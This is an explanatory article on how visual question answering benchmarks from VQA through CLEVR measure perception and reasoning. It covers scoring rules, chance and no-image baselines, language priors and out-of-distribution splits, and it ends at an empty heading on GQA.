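# From VQA to MMMU: how tests of image understanding moved from perception to reasoning, and what their scores can and cannot show

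## What a visual question answering test measures

Visual question answering is the task of answering a written question about an image, such as a photograph, a chart, an X-ray or a page of sheet music. The survey *Visual Question Answering* (Huynh, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) divides the questions into closed ones, which come with a fixed set of answers, and open ones, which the system must answer in its own words. Researchers mostly use the task to test AI systems. They give a system questions with known answers and report the share it gets right. A fixed collection of such questions, with its reference answers and scoring rule, is called a benchmark. The first large one, VQA, appeared in 2015. *MMMU* (Yue, Ni and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known exam-style one, which is set at university level.

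An ordinary score on a visual question answering test records only whether the model's answers were right. Since the first of these tests, researchers have argued over when a right answer also shows that the model saw and reasoned, and whether a high score is evidence of those abilities depends on that question. Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj (2025), in *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination*, describe the newer aim of testing as getting the right answer "for the right reasons".

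### One question, from picture to score

A test question might show a small diagram of the kind found in an introductory computer science course. The diagram has two circles side by side. An arrow from outside the circles points to the left one, and the right one has a double outline. An arrow marked 1 runs from each circle to the other, and an arrow marked 0 loops from each circle back to itself. The question is "Which string does this machine accept?", and the options are (A) 0110, (B) 1001, (C) 1011 and (D) 0000.

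The diagram shows a finite automaton, an idealized machine that reads a string one symbol at a time and follows the matching arrow. The machine starts at the circle with the loose arrow and accepts a string if it ends at the circle with the double outline, called an "accept state". Since every 1 moves it to the other circle and every 0 leaves it where it is, it accepts exactly the strings with an odd number of 1s. The answer is (C).

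To test a model on this, a program sends it the picture and the text, usually with instructions about format. In *WildTableBench* (2026), a test about photographed tables, the prompt includes instructions to work step by step and end with a line marked "Final answer". The model returns anything from one letter to several pages of text, and the program has to find the answer in it. Yue and colleagues do this with search patterns that pick out numbers and concluding phrases. If a response contains no valid answer, their program chooses an option at random for a multiple-choice question and marks the response wrong for an open one.

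Search patterns can pick out the wrong answer, because a response to the automaton question may well discuss all four strings before settling on one. *VISTA-Bench* (2026) therefore passes the response to a second language model, which is instructed to report the option the first model chose and not to solve the question again. *Diagram-MMU* (2026) tries fixed rules first and sends only the doubtful cases to a language model judge. The judge agreed with the majority of human raters in 94.3% of 70 such cases.

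How a test extracts answers from responses can change a score considerably. The first parser for *MedVision* (2025), a test of measurement on medical images, accepted answers only inside one pair of tags. It rejected between 7.8% and 21.0% of responses, depending on the task, and most of those contained a complete answer in another format. Picking an option at random when the parser finds no answer inflates the score instead. On a four-option test, a model that gives no usable answer to a fifth of the questions gains about five percentage points of accuracy from the random picks.

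Finally, the program compares each extracted answer with the reference, gives one point for a match and zero otherwise, and averages the points. This average is called answer accuracy, the share of questions whose final answer matches the reference. Any working the model wrote has no effect on the score. Educational testers call this "number right" scoring, and *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) repeats their old complaint that it does not distinguish a lucky guess from understanding and gives no credit for partial knowledge.

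### Inside a vision-language model

The systems that take these tests today are vision-language models, which accept images and text as input and produce text. Most have the same basic plan. An image encoder divides the picture into small patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. A projector, usually a small neural network, converts those lists into the form in which a language model represents words. The language model then receives the converted patches together with the words of the question, and writes an answer piece by piece. (Huynh and colleagues describe the older arrangement, in which one network encoded the image, another encoded the question, and a third component merged the two results before a decoder produced the answer.)

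Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, built an extreme version of this design. They took an image encoder with about 400 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and a text-only language model with 743 billion, joined them with a projector of 50 million parameters, and trained only the projector. The encoder and projector together hold less than a tenth of one percent of the system's parameters. Developers now more often train the encoder and the language model together on mixed data, so the two are seldom this clearly divided. But encoders still make up a fairly small part of most such models, according to the survey *Towards Efficient Large Vision-Language Models* (2026).

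In this design, the language model receives the encoder's output, passed through the projector, followed by the question. If the image is removed, the model can still read the question and will answer it from what it learned in training, sometimes correctly. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, give the example "How tall is the refrigerator?", which a model can answer from the usual dimensions of refrigerators. When Lee and colleagues ran their system on MMMU with and without the images, the images helped in accounting, where they held figures that the question did not repeat, but not in art, where general knowledge was sufficient.

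### Perception, knowledge and reasoning

Yue and colleagues say their test measures a model's perception, knowledge and reasoning. Perception means extracting what the image shows, such as objects, text, positions and counts. Knowledge is the information the model needs beyond what the image and question supply. Reasoning means deriving an answer in steps from the image, the text and that knowledge.

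The automaton question requires all of them. A model has to see which circle has the double outline and where each arrow goes. It also has to know what a double outline means, because the picture doesn't explain it, and then trace the strings along the arrows.

Suppose a model answers (A), 0110. It may have seen the double outline on the wrong circle, which would make 0110 appear to end in the accept state. It may have seen the outline correctly but thought it meant that the machine rejects any string ending there, which would also make 0110 look acceptable. Or it may have read the diagram correctly and lost its place at the second 1. The score sheet records the same wrong answer in all three cases. Yue and colleagues report a real case of the second error, in which GPT-4V, an OpenAI model, identified the double circles in a similar diagram but failed to interpret them as accept states.

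A correct answer can be just as uninformative. Suppose a model treats the double outline as the start and the plain circle as the finish, and so traces every string backwards through the diagram. Because the machine is symmetrical, an odd number of 1s still leads from the supposed start to the supposed finish, and the model answers (C). It gets full marks despite misreading the double outline, the one symbol the question was supposed to test.

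The borders between the three abilities are a matter of convention. *Lost in Perception* (Jaiswal, Uppalapati and colleagues, 2026) draws the line between identification and derivation, and counts recognizing the principle that a diagram depicts as part of perception. *MMErroR* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) has separate categories for misapplying knowledge and misunderstanding the question. One error can also lead to others. Jaiswal and colleagues trace cases in physics and geometry where a model misidentifies one element of a diagram, builds a mistaken explanation on it and so arrives at a wrong quantity. The working then contains perceptual, conceptual and numerical mistakes that all result from the initial misidentification.

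They separate the causes by varying what the model receives: the question alone, the question with the image, or the question with a caption in place of the image, written by either the model itself or a person. A model that fails with the diagram but succeeds with the human caption probably misperceived the diagram. If it fails with both, the problem probably lies in a later step. The method seems sound to me, except that a caption that calls the right-hand circle "the accept state" tells the model what the circle means as well as what the diagram shows, and either could explain the improvement.

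### Chance level and the correction for guessing

Random guessing on a four-option question succeeds a quarter of the time on average. This accuracy is called the chance level, and it depends on the number of options: 50% with two, 20% with five. A program can sometimes beat chance without looking at anything, by giving the same answer every time. Brown and colleagues found that more than half of the counting questions in VSI-Bench, a test of spatial understanding from video, have the answer "2", so a program that always answered "2" would get most of them right. Some researchers therefore use the accuracy of the best constant answer as the floor, as *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) does for its tasks. Yue and colleagues report two floors for MMMU, one for choosing an option at random and one for choosing the most frequent option in each subject.

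Examiners of human students have long tried to subtract the guesses; the review *Scoring Single-Response Multiple-Choice Items* dates an early formula to 1920. The argument behind the usual correction is short. Suppose a test-taker knows a fraction k of the answers and guesses blindly on the rest. With a chance level of g, accuracy will be

a = k + (1 − k)g,

and solving for k gives

k = (a − g)/(1 − g).

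The corrected score is 0 at chance level and 1 for a perfect score. If a model scores 60% on a four-option test with the images and 40% without them, its corrected scores are (0.60 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.467 and (0.40 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.20. Without the images, the model keeps about 43% of its corrected score, compared with two thirds of its raw score.

Teachers know the same rule as a penalty for wrong answers. Frary (1988), in *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests*, writes it as R − W/(C − 1), where R is the number right, W the number wrong and C the number of options. On a four-option test, each wrong answer subtracts a third of a point, so a blind guess gains nothing on average. Dividing this score by the number of questions gives (a − g)/(1 − g) if the test-taker answers every question. Where the number of options varies within a test, *MuseBench* (2026) applies the correction to each question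 separately and then averages the results.

If every model answers every question and all the questions have the same chance level, the correction cannot change the models' ranking, because it only stretches the scale. It is useful for comparing tests with different numbers of options, and for ratios like the one above. It does not recover the score a model would have had if guessing were impossible, and Frary calls the name "correction for guessing" a severe misnomer. The formula assumes that people either know an answer or guess blindly, but people often have partial knowledge. In Frary's example, a student knows none of the answers to 15 four-option questions but can rule out one wrong option on each. By guessing among the remaining three, the student can expect 5 right and 10 wrong, for a corrected score of 5 − 10/3, or 1⅔ points. A language model has plenty of this partial knowledge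 when the picture is missing.

### The no-image baseline

To measure how many questions a model can answer from partial knowledge, researchers run it on the same questions without the pictures. The resulting accuracy is the no-image baseline. It might be surprisingly high on the automaton question. Three of the four strings are palindromes with an even number of 1s, while 1011 is not a palindrome and has an odd number of 1s, so a model familiar with how people write exam questions could pick the odd one out. It could also have learned that machines that check for an odd number of 1s are a common classroom exercise.

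*From Accuracy to Visual Dependence* (2026) defines the "blind gap" as accuracy without the image minus chance accuracy, and the "visual gain" as accuracy with the image minus accuracy without it. The 60% accuracy of the model in the worked example is the sum of 25 points from chance, a blind gap of 15 points and a visual gain of 20 points.

The visual gain doesn't show how many questions the model used the picture for, because it is a net figure. A gain of 20 questions in a hundred could mean that the model got 30 right only with the picture and another 10 right only without it. Jaiswal and colleagues did find cases where adding a diagram turned a right answer into a wrong one. A model that can answer a question without the image may also still use the image when it has one. Its success without the image shows only that the question can be answered without looking, which depends on the question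 as much as on the model.

A low baseline is also limited evidence. Brown and colleagues point out that it measures what a model can already answer without the picture, not what it could learn to answer that way after training on questions with the same regularities. A question that does require the picture may require only a glance at it, so the baseline helps show whether a test requires seeing but gives very little evidence about whether it requires reasoning.

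### The human baseline

The other common point of comparison is people's accuracy on the same questions, which is less reliable than it looks. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 101 papers that introduce such benchmarks and found that 52 report no human baseline. Of the 49 that do, one states a time limit and one states the screen resolution.

Kang and colleagues had people answer 960 questions from ten benchmarks under four viewing conditions. In the hardest, participants saw the image for 80 milliseconds and only then read the question. In the easiest, they read the question first and looked at the image for as long as they liked. People's accuracy differed by 14 percentage points between these two conditions, enough that some models scored above people in the hardest condition and below them in the easiest.

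The human score also depends on who takes the test. For MMMU, Yue and colleagues recruited 90 college seniors, three for each of 30 subjects, to answer questions in their own subject. The students could consult their textbooks but not the internet. This is a sensible standard for expertise, but an odd comparison for a model that answers questions in all 30 subjects without textbooks.

Kang and colleagues recommend showing people the question first, letting them view the image at their own pace, and giving them the same options and scoring as the model. They treat the resulting score as a reference point, not the limit of human ability. Many of the questions that their participants got wrong and strong models got right came from benchmarks with small targets in large images. Those targets may have been too small to make out on the screen.

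## 2015 to 2018: the VQA dataset and answers found without looking

### Questions instead of captions

Before VQA, much of the research that joined vision and language was about captioning, in which a system writes a sentence describing a photograph. A system could write a decent caption while recognizing very little. *Yin and Yang* (Zhang, Goyal and colleagues, 2015) gives the example "A giraffe is standing in grass next to a tree". This caption fits most of the giraffe pictures in COCO, a large Microsoft collection of everyday photographs, so a system that recognizes only the giraffe can add the grass and the tree and usually be right.

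Captions are also hard to grade because one picture can have many good captions. Kafle and Kanan (2016), in *Visual Question Answering: Datasets, Algorithms, and Future Challenges*, describe a system whose captions scored higher than human ones on BLEU, an automatic metric that counts overlapping word sequences. Only 23.3% of human judges thought the system's captions were at least as good as the human ones.

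In *VQA*, Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) proposed asking questions instead. A question determines which detail of the picture matters, and the answer is usually short enough for a program to grade. Of the answers they collected for photographs, 89% were a single word. They also checked that their questions went beyond what captions contain. People who saw the photograph scored 83.30%, compared with 57.47% for people who were given only the question and a human-written caption.

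To build the dataset, they took 204,721 photographs from COCO and paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to write three questions about each. In pilot studies they had asked for questions that would trouble a toddler, an alien or a smart robot, and the robot version produced the most interesting and varied ones. The final instructions described a robot that could already name objects and recognize scenes, colors and facial expressions. The worker's task was to "stump this smart robot" with a question that any person could easily answer from the picture. The instructions also told workers to ask only questions that required the image, and showed them what others had already asked about it. This produced 614,163 questions, such as "What is the mustache made of?" and "How many slices of pizza are there?" (A smaller part of the dataset uses 50,000 clip-art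 scenes, for researchers who wanted to study reasoning without the difficulty of recognizing real objects.)

### Ten answers per question

Ten other workers then answered each question with a word or brief phrase. People often disagree about such answers, so the scoring rule gives credit according to how many of the ten gave the same answer as the model:

accuracy = min(number of people who gave that answer / 3, 1).

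Suppose six people answered that a sofa was "white", two "off-white", one "tan" and one "beige". A model that answers "white" gets full marks, "off-white" gets 2/3, "tan" gets 1/3 and "brown" gets nothing. Before comparing answers, the program puts them in lower case, turns number words into digits and removes articles and punctuation. It then requires an exact match, so "happy" and "joyful" count as different answers.

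Agrawal, Lu and colleagues then average a model's score over the ten possible groups of nine people. This puts models on the same footing as people, whose answers can each be compared only with those of the other nine. Eight of the groups contain both people who said "off-white", and the other two contain only one, so the average is 0.8 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/3 = 0.6. By the same arithmetic, one match gives 0.3, three give 0.9, and four or more give full marks.

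The rule is generous to minority answers. Kafle and Kanan point out that if eight people say "yes" and two say "no", the basic formula still gives "no" a score of 0.67. For more than 13% of the yes/no questions, more than three people gave each answer, so a model gets full marks whichever it picks. A program that always answers "yes" scores 71% on yes/no questions, although "yes" is the majority answer to only 58% of them. But full marks are impossible on over 59% of "why" questions, because no three people gave exactly the same answer.

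People reach only 83.30% because their score measures how often they agree on the wording as well as how well they see. They score 95.77% on yes/no questions and 72.67% on questions whose answer is not yes, no or a number.

### The first no-image baselines

Agrawal, Lu and colleagues tested people and models with and without the photographs. Their best model used the older design, with separate networks for image and question, and chose its answer from the 1,000 most common answers in the training data.

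| Who answered | Question only | Question and image |
|---|---|---|
| People | 40.81% | 83.30% |
| Best model | 50.39% | 57.75% |

Seeing the photograph raised people's accuracy by 42 points and the model's by about 7. Most of the model's gain came from the open category of objects, colors, activities and so on, where its accuracy rose from 30.03% to 43.08%. The image added about two points each on yes/no and number questions.

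The left-hand column is more surprising, because the model scored almost ten points higher than people when neither had the picture. People had to guess from general knowledge. The model surely had no more of that, but it had trained on about 370,000 questions written by the same kind of worker about the same kind of photograph, and had learned which answers tend to go with which questions. On questions beginning "What sport", people without the image scored 17.86%, and a simple question-only model scored 37.96%.

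### Tennis, clock towers and bare trees

A language prior is a pattern that lets a model guess well from the question alone. In *Making the V in VQA Matter*, Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) found that "tennis" is the right answer to 41% of the VQA questions that start with "What sport is", and "2" to 39% of those that start with "How many". A program that answers "yes" to every question that starts with "Do you see a", without reading the rest, is right 87% of the time.

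These regularities have different causes. Some reflect the world itself. Kafle and Kanan found 73 questions asking "What color are the trees?", and the majority answer to 70 of them was green. The tennis figure presumably depends more on which sports appear in COCO.

The 87% has a less obvious cause, which Zhang and colleagues identified and Goyal and colleagues call a "visual priming bias". The workers were looking at the picture while they wrote their questions, and people rarely ask "Is there a clock tower in the picture?" unless there is one. As a result, "yes" is the right answer to 98% of the questions that begin "Is there a clock".

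Priming can also favor "no". In the clip-art part of the dataset, Zhang and colleagues found 22 questions beginning "Are there leaves on", and answering "no" to all of them scored 98.18%. Many scenes had leafy trees, but these are unremarkable, so people asked about leaves when the branches were bare.

Telling workers to write questions that require the image could not prevent this. A worker who asks about a clock tower has followed the instruction, since nobody could answer that question from common sense. The pattern appears only across thousands of questions, and a model trains on all of them.

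Agrawal, Batra and Parikh (2016), in *Analyzing the Behavior of Visual Question Answering Models*, tested whether models rely on such priors even when they have the image. They studied three models, including MCB, which had won that year's VQA Challenge, an annual competition on the dataset. When given only the first half of each question, MCB gave the same answer as it did for the full question 45% of the time. They also examined 263 questions that were each paired with at least 25 different images. MCB gave the same answer for at least half of the images on 40% of these questions, and the simplest of the three models did so on 56%.

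They called such models "stubborn" but added that the behavior is in some sense correct, because training rewards a model for matching the answers in the dataset. If repeating "tennis" achieves that, the model will learn to repeat it, so on this view the problem to fix was in the dataset.

### Building pairs for VQA v2

Zhang and colleagues had tried a fix for yes/no questions about the clip-art scenes. They showed workers a scene and a question, and asked them to change the scene as little as possible so that the answer flipped. For "Is a cloud covering the sun?", a worker could drag the sun into open sky. This produced two nearly identical scenes with opposite answers to the same question.

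This design also allows a stricter score, in which a model gets credit only if it answers correctly for both scenes in a pair. A model that ignores the image must give both scenes the same answer, so it scores zero. Zhang and colleagues' best model had an ordinary accuracy of 74.65% on the balanced test but got both scenes right in only 34.73% of pairs.

Nobody could edit 200,000 photographs this way in 2016, so Goyal and colleagues looked for existing photographs to pair with them instead. For each photograph in VQA, they used an object-recognition neural network to find the 24 most similar photographs in the collection. They showed a worker these 24 images with the original question and answer, and the worker picked one for which the question still made sense but the answer was different. For example, "What is the woman doing?" makes sense only if the new picture has a woman in it. Ten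 new workers then answered the question for the chosen image, and their most common answer became the reference answer. The resulting dataset, VQA v2, has about 1.1 million image-question pairs.

Goyal and colleagues explain that a seemingly simpler fix, making every answer equally common across the dataset, would still let a program answer without using the image. Suppose half the questions in a test begin "Is there a clock", and the answer to 98% of them is "yes". The other half begin some other way, and the answer to 98% of them is "no". "Yes" and "no" are equally common across the whole test, but a program that reads only the opening words gets 98% right.

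The spread of answers once the question is known, written P(A|Q), matters here rather than the overall spread, P(A). Entropy measures either spread, and is 1 bit for an even split between two answers and 0 when the answer is certain. In the imaginary test, the entropy of the answers is 1 bit overall but only about 0.14 bits given the question's opening words, so those words alone nearly determine the answer. Pairing raises the entropy given the question, because each question now comes with two images and two answers. In VQA v2, the entropy of answers within each question type, averaged over the types, rose by 56%.

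The balance is not perfect. For 22% of the questions, workers reported that none of the 24 images was suitable. Sometimes the object was so small in the original image that similar images didn't contain it, or the alternative answer was too rare, as with a banana that isn't yellow. For about 9% of the questions, the answer from the ten new workers was the same as before, either because they disagreed with the person who chose the image or because that person had made a mistake.

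Because of these gaps, a blind program can score higher than the idea of pairs suggests. Suppose a program has memorized the answers to 100 original questions. It gets the 22 without partners right. If the 9% applies to the other 78, it gets both images right for about 7 of them and one of the two for about 71. That is roughly 107 correct answers out of 178, or 60%, compared with 50% if every question had a partner with a different answer.

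### What the image added

Goyal and colleagues then took models trained on the original VQA and tested them on the balanced data. MCB's score fell from 60.36% to 54.22%, and the language-only model's fell from 48.21% to 41.40%. They also retrained the models on the balanced data. The middle row of the table shows a simple model designed much like the language-only one, except that it receives the image.

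| Model | Trained and tested on original | Trained on original, tested on balanced | Trained and tested on balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language only | 48.21% | 41.40% | 43.01% |
| Simple model with image | 54.40% | 47.56% | 51.62% |
| MCB | 60.36% | 54.22% | 59.14% |

Goyal and colleagues took the drop as confirmation that models had been exploiting language priors, and the gap between MCB and the language-only model supports this reading. MCB scored 12.15 points higher than the language-only model on the original data and 12.82 points higher on the balanced data. The image therefore added about as much as before, and MCB mostly lost points that a model could get without the image. The simple model is a fairer comparison, because MCB is also more powerful than the language-only model in other ways. With the simple model, the image added 6.19 points before balancing and 6.16 after.

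Retraining on the balanced set made more difference, raising the image's contribution to 16.13 points for MCB and 8.61 for the simple model. Part of the increase came from the balanced set being about twice as large, but with a balanced set of the original size the contributions were still 14.61 and 7.76 points. Models apparently learn to use the image more when the question alone is a poorer guide to the answer.

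After training on the balanced data, another of Goyal and colleagues' models scored 54.57% but got both images right for only 17.7% of pairs, up from 13.5% before retraining. It gave the two images the same answer 49.4% of the time. A language-only model scored 43%, so it could clearly still exploit some regularities in a dataset designed to prevent success without the images. Other researchers instead used programs to generate the questions, which gave them direct control over the answers.

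### VQA-CP: changing the answers between training and test

Even in VQA v2, the training and test questions come from the same pool, so a model that learns the remaining regularities in training does better on the test. *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (Agrawal, Batra and colleagues, 2017) removed that advantage by dividing the existing questions differently between training and test. The result was VQA-CP, for "changing priors", with one version made from each edition of VQA.

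They first grouped questions that had the same opening words and the same answer. "What color is the dog?" with the answer "white" goes in a group with "What color is the plate?", also answered "white". The dog question with the answer "black" goes in another group. They then assigned each whole group to either training or testing, while making sure that nearly all the words in the test also occurred in training. A model might therefore see many color questions answered "white" in training and then have to answer "black" in the test. The word "black" would have appeared in training, but not as the answer to that kind of question. In the first version, the most common answer to "What sport" questions is "tennis" in training and "skiing" in the test.

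All the models they tried did far worse:

| Model | VQA v1 | VQA-CP v1 | VQA v2 | VQA-CP v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 48.23% | 20.16% | 43.01% | 15.95% |
| NMN | 54.83% | 29.64% | 51.62% | 27.47% |
| SAN | 55.86% | 26.88% | 52.02% | 24.96% |
| MCB | 60.97% | 34.39% | 59.71% | 36.33% |

In the first version of VQA-CP, MCB's accuracy on yes/no questions was 37.96%, well below the roughly 50% expected from random guessing. The answers it had learned to expect in training were therefore leading it away from what the pictures showed.

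Two models also switched rank between VQA and VQA-CP. SAN (Stacked Attention Networks) uses the question to pick out relevant regions of the image, in several passes. NMN (Neural Module Networks) breaks the question into parts and assembles a network from small modules, such as one that finds dogs and one that counts them. SAN led by about one point on VQA v1 but trailed by almost three on VQA-CP v1. The ranking also reversed between VQA v2 and VQA-CP v2. The model with the higher ordinary VQA score was therefore the one that relied more on test answers following the same pattern as training answers.

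It is not clear that a model should be marked down for this. If most plates are white, "white" is a sensible guess about a plate that is hard to make out, and a person would guess the same. Agrawal, Batra and colleagues accept this and suggest that future models could fall back on such knowledge when they are uncertain about what an image shows. On VQA-CP, only the size of the drop in score distinguishes a model that uses the prior as a last resort from one that never uses the image.

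They also built a model, GVQA, which separates recognizing what is in the image from working out what kind of answer the question calls for. It scored 39.23% on VQA-CP v1, over 12 points more than SAN, the model they developed it from. But nearly all of the improvement was on yes/no questions, where accuracy rose from 35.34% to 64.72%. Accuracy on the open category went from 24.70% to 24.86%.

### How to win by knowing the shift

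Over the next few years, many researchers published methods that raised scores on VQA-CP, and they often attributed the gains to models using the right part of the picture. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, tested that explanation on two such methods, HINT and SCR. Both use records of which image regions people consider important, and train the model to be sensitive to those regions. On VQA-CP v2, HINT raised a standard model's score from 40.1% to 48.2%, and SCR raised it to 49.1%.

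Shrestha and colleagues repeated the training with the importance scores reversed, so that the model learned to attend to irrelevant regions. The two methods scored 48.0% and 49.2%, and random regions worked equally well. The researchers then dropped the regions altogether and, on 1% of the training questions, penalized the model for giving any answer a high score, right or wrong. That produced 48.9%. They argue that all these methods disrupt training enough to weaken the model's language priors. This helps when the test answers contradict the training answers and hurts otherwise. On VQA v2, where the test answers follow the same pattern as the training answers, both methods lowered accuracy by about three points.

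Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020) raised the broader objection, in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, that methods were gaining by exploiting the known shift. Because of how VQA-CP sorts its questions, answers that are common in training tend to be rare in the test, and vice versa. A method can exploit this by favoring answers that were rare in training.

Suppose 90% of the training answers to some type of question are "no" and 10% are "yes". Taking the inverse of each frequency and rescaling gives 10% for "no" and 90% for "yes". A program that ignores the image and everything in the question except its type, and answers at random in these new proportions, will be right 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time if the test set exactly reverses the training proportions. When Teney and colleagues ran such a program on VQA-CP v2, it scored 83.25% on yes/no questions, while the best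 published method in their comparison scored 72.78%. The random program also scored higher on questions about numbers, with 49.30% against 31.12%. On the open category, which has too many possible answers for this to work, it scored 0.02%.

Some researchers benefited from the reversal without intending to. VQA-CP has no separate validation set, the data normally used to choose a model's settings, so most researchers used the test set for this. Someone who tries many settings and keeps the one with the best test score will tend to end up with a model that reverses the training answers, even if they don't know why it works.

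Researchers usually checked that a method did no harm under ordinary conditions by retraining the model on VQA v2 and reporting its accuracy there. This check missed the problem because VQA v2 is fairly balanced, so a method that reverses the training frequencies has little to reverse. Teney and colleagues showed this with a simple method that pairs questions with random images during training and penalizes the model for still producing the right answer. It reached 55.37% on the VQA-CP test, more than any published method they listed, and seemed to lower accuracy by less than three points when the model was retrained on VQA v2. But when they tested the VQA-CP-trained model on 8,000 questions held back from the same training data, its accuracy was 54.24%, over ten points below that of the unmodified model.

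They did not conclude that VQA-CP was useless. A milder setting of the same method improved the open category by about two points on the test, with a similar loss on the held-back questions, and they took this as a sign of some real improvement. They recommended reporting the open category on its own and testing the same model on both kinds of data. Neither step would help with the other limitation, also noted by Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj, that VQA-CP changes only the relation between questions and answers. A model that copes with that change may still fail when something else changes.

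### Passing the human score

Accuracy on VQA v2 kept rising. MCB had scored 62.27% on its official test set in 2016. *Achieving Human Parity on Visual Question Answering* (2021) reported 81.26% for a system called AliceMind-MMU, just above the human score of 80.83%. But people were still ahead on yes/no questions (95.48% to 93.55%) and far ahead on numbers (81.29% to 72.01%). The system's overall lead came from the open category, where it scored 72.67% and people scored 67.97%. People lose the most marks for differences in wording in that category, and a model trained on hundreds of thousands of these answers has a good chance of learning which word the annotators prefer.

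Sheng, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering*, had people question a leading model about a picture until it gave a wrong answer. A wide range of other models also did poorly on these questions, although accuracy on VQA v2 was by then close to the human level.

Models could also answer many questions in the exam-style tests of the 2020s without seeing the images. When Kang and colleagues withheld the images from their 960 questions in 2026, models still answered between 49% and 60% of them correctly.

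## 2017 to 2022: CLEVR, GQA and questions with known reasoning steps

The workers who wrote VQA's questions asked whatever occurred to them, so nobody could say exactly which steps an answer required. Researchers also discovered the patterns in the answers only after models had learned them. Some researchers therefore had programs write the questions. A program with a full description of a scene can compute the answers and record each step. It can also discard questions until no answer is much more common than the others.

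### CLEVR: scenes and questions from a program

*CLEVR* (Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues, 2016) is the best-known test of this kind. It is named partly after Clever Hans, a horse of the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to cues from the people around it.

To make each CLEVR picture, a program generates a scene of three to ten objects. Each is a cube, sphere or cylinder, large or small, metal or rubber, in one of eight colors. The program records every object's attributes and its position relative to the others in a structure called a scene graph, and rendering software turns this into a picture. The dataset has 100,000 pictures and about a million questions. General knowledge doesn't help answer the questions, because a rubber cylinder, for example, can be any of the eight colors.

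Each question also exists as a program made of simple functions, which produces the answer when it runs on the scene graph. In one of the paper's scenes, a large brown cube stands at the back, with a gray cylinder and a small brown cube in front of it. The question "What color is the cube behind the cylinder?" has this program:

| Step | Function | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Take the whole scene | All three objects |
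| 2 | Keep the cylinders | The gray cylinder |
| 3 | Check that exactly one object is left | The gray cylinder |
| 4 | Find everything behind it | The large cube |
| 5 | Keep the cubes | The large cube |
| 6 | Check that exactly one object is left | The large cube |
| 7 | Look up its color | Brown |

The questions come from 90 "families", each consisting of one program with blanks and about four ways of wording the question. To write a question, the generator picks a family, fills in the blanks with colors, shapes and so on, and runs the program. It rejects "What color is the cube to the right of the sphere?" if several cubes are to the right of the sphere, because the question then has no single answer, or if the scene has only one cube, because the sphere is then irrelevant. Finally, it discards questions until the answers within each family are about equally common.

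This control is good but incomplete. A question-only model still scored about 60% on questions about whether an object exists, where random guessing would score 50%. Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues suspect that the length of the question helps the model answer, since a scene is less likely to contain a "large red cube" than a "red cube".

The example in the table has a different weakness. Both cubes are brown, so a model that ignores the words "behind the cylinder" can still answer correctly. The researchers call the shortest program that gives the correct answer the "effective question", which here is "What color is the cube?" On questions about attributes, models did worse as the effective question got longer, but not as the full program did. So even when the steps are known, a correct answer doesn't show that the model carried them all out.

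### How quickly models passed people

The first CLEVR results exposed a weakness that an overall VQA score could not have shown. This table gives the main figures as Santoro, Raposo and colleagues (2017), in *A simple neural network module for relational reasoning*, report them:

| Who answered | All questions | Naming an attribute | Comparing attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question-only model | 46.8% | 36.8% | 51.8% |
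| Best model in the CLEVR paper | 68.5% | 85.3% | 52.3% |
| Relation network | 95.5% | 97.9% | 97.1% |
| People | 92.6% | 95.0% | 96.0% |

The best of the original models could usually name an object's color or shape, but it did little better than chance when asked whether two objects had the same color or shape.

Santoro and colleagues' relation network, published in June 2017, addressed this directly. It divides the image into a grid of cells and applies one small neural network, g, to every pair of cells together with the question. It then adds up the results and passes the sum to a second network, f, which picks the answer:

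answer = f(Σ g(oᵢ, oⱼ, q)),

where oᵢ and oⱼ are two cells and q is the question. Comparing things in pairs is built into the design, so the model doesn't have to discover that it should.

A month earlier, Johnson, Hariharan and colleagues (2017), in *Inferring and Executing Programs for Visual Reasoning*, had reached 96.9% with a model that translates the question into a program and assembles a neural network to match. Unlike the relation network, it was trained with the correct programs. So models passed the human score about six months after CLEVR came out. *Neural-Symbolic VQA* (2018) introduced a system that converts the picture into a list of objects and the question into a program, then runs the program as ordinary code. It scored 99.8%. Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues had warned about similar systems when they introduced CLEVR, writing that one built around knowledge of the CLEVR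 world might do well there and fail elsewhere.

### What a CLEVR score left out

Three follow-up tests kept the simple shapes and changed something else.

Johnson, Hariharan and colleagues had people write questions about CLEVR pictures, asking for ones that a smart robot would find hard. They kept the questions that at least two of three other workers could answer. A version of their model that scored 95.4% on CLEVR's own questions scored 54.0% on these. Further training on human-written questions raised its score to 66.6%. Some questions, such as "What color is the object with a unique shape?", required functions that the model did not have.

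The second test, CLEVR-CoGenT, changed which colors went with which shapes. In training, every cube is gray, blue, brown or yellow, and every cylinder is red, green, purple or cyan. In the test, cubes and cylinders swap colors. The same model's accuracy fell from 96.6% to 73.7%. Johnson, Hariharan and colleagues point out that a model that has never seen a red cube has no reason to learn that "red" refers to a color and not a shape.

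*CLOSURE* (Bahdanau, de Vries and colleagues, 2019) kept the same pictures and recombined familiar phrases into new questions. Some CLEVR questions identify an object by matching it to another, as in "the same size as the brown cube", and others compare two objects, but none puts a matching phrase inside a comparison. On one set of yes/no questions that did, a strong model called MAC scored 65.3%. Neural-Symbolic VQA scored 96.1% on that set, but only 33.3% on questions that joined a position and a match with "and", such as a question about the thing that is left of the red cylinder and the same size as the red block.

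The Neural-Symbolic VQA result is the most informative because that system's functions work perfectly in any order, so its errors came from translating the new sentences into programs. After training on 36 examples of each of the seven new question types, with their programs, it scored 100% on all seven. The system therefore needed little training to learn the missing skill, but its original score of 99.8% had not shown that the skill was missing.

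None of these tests used photographs. CLEVR's images were deliberately easy to perceive, so a high score showed that a model could chain simple operations over a few clean shapes, mostly in combinations like those in its training data. It was very little evidence of how the model would handle a photograph of a cluttered kitchen.

### GQA: the same method on photographs

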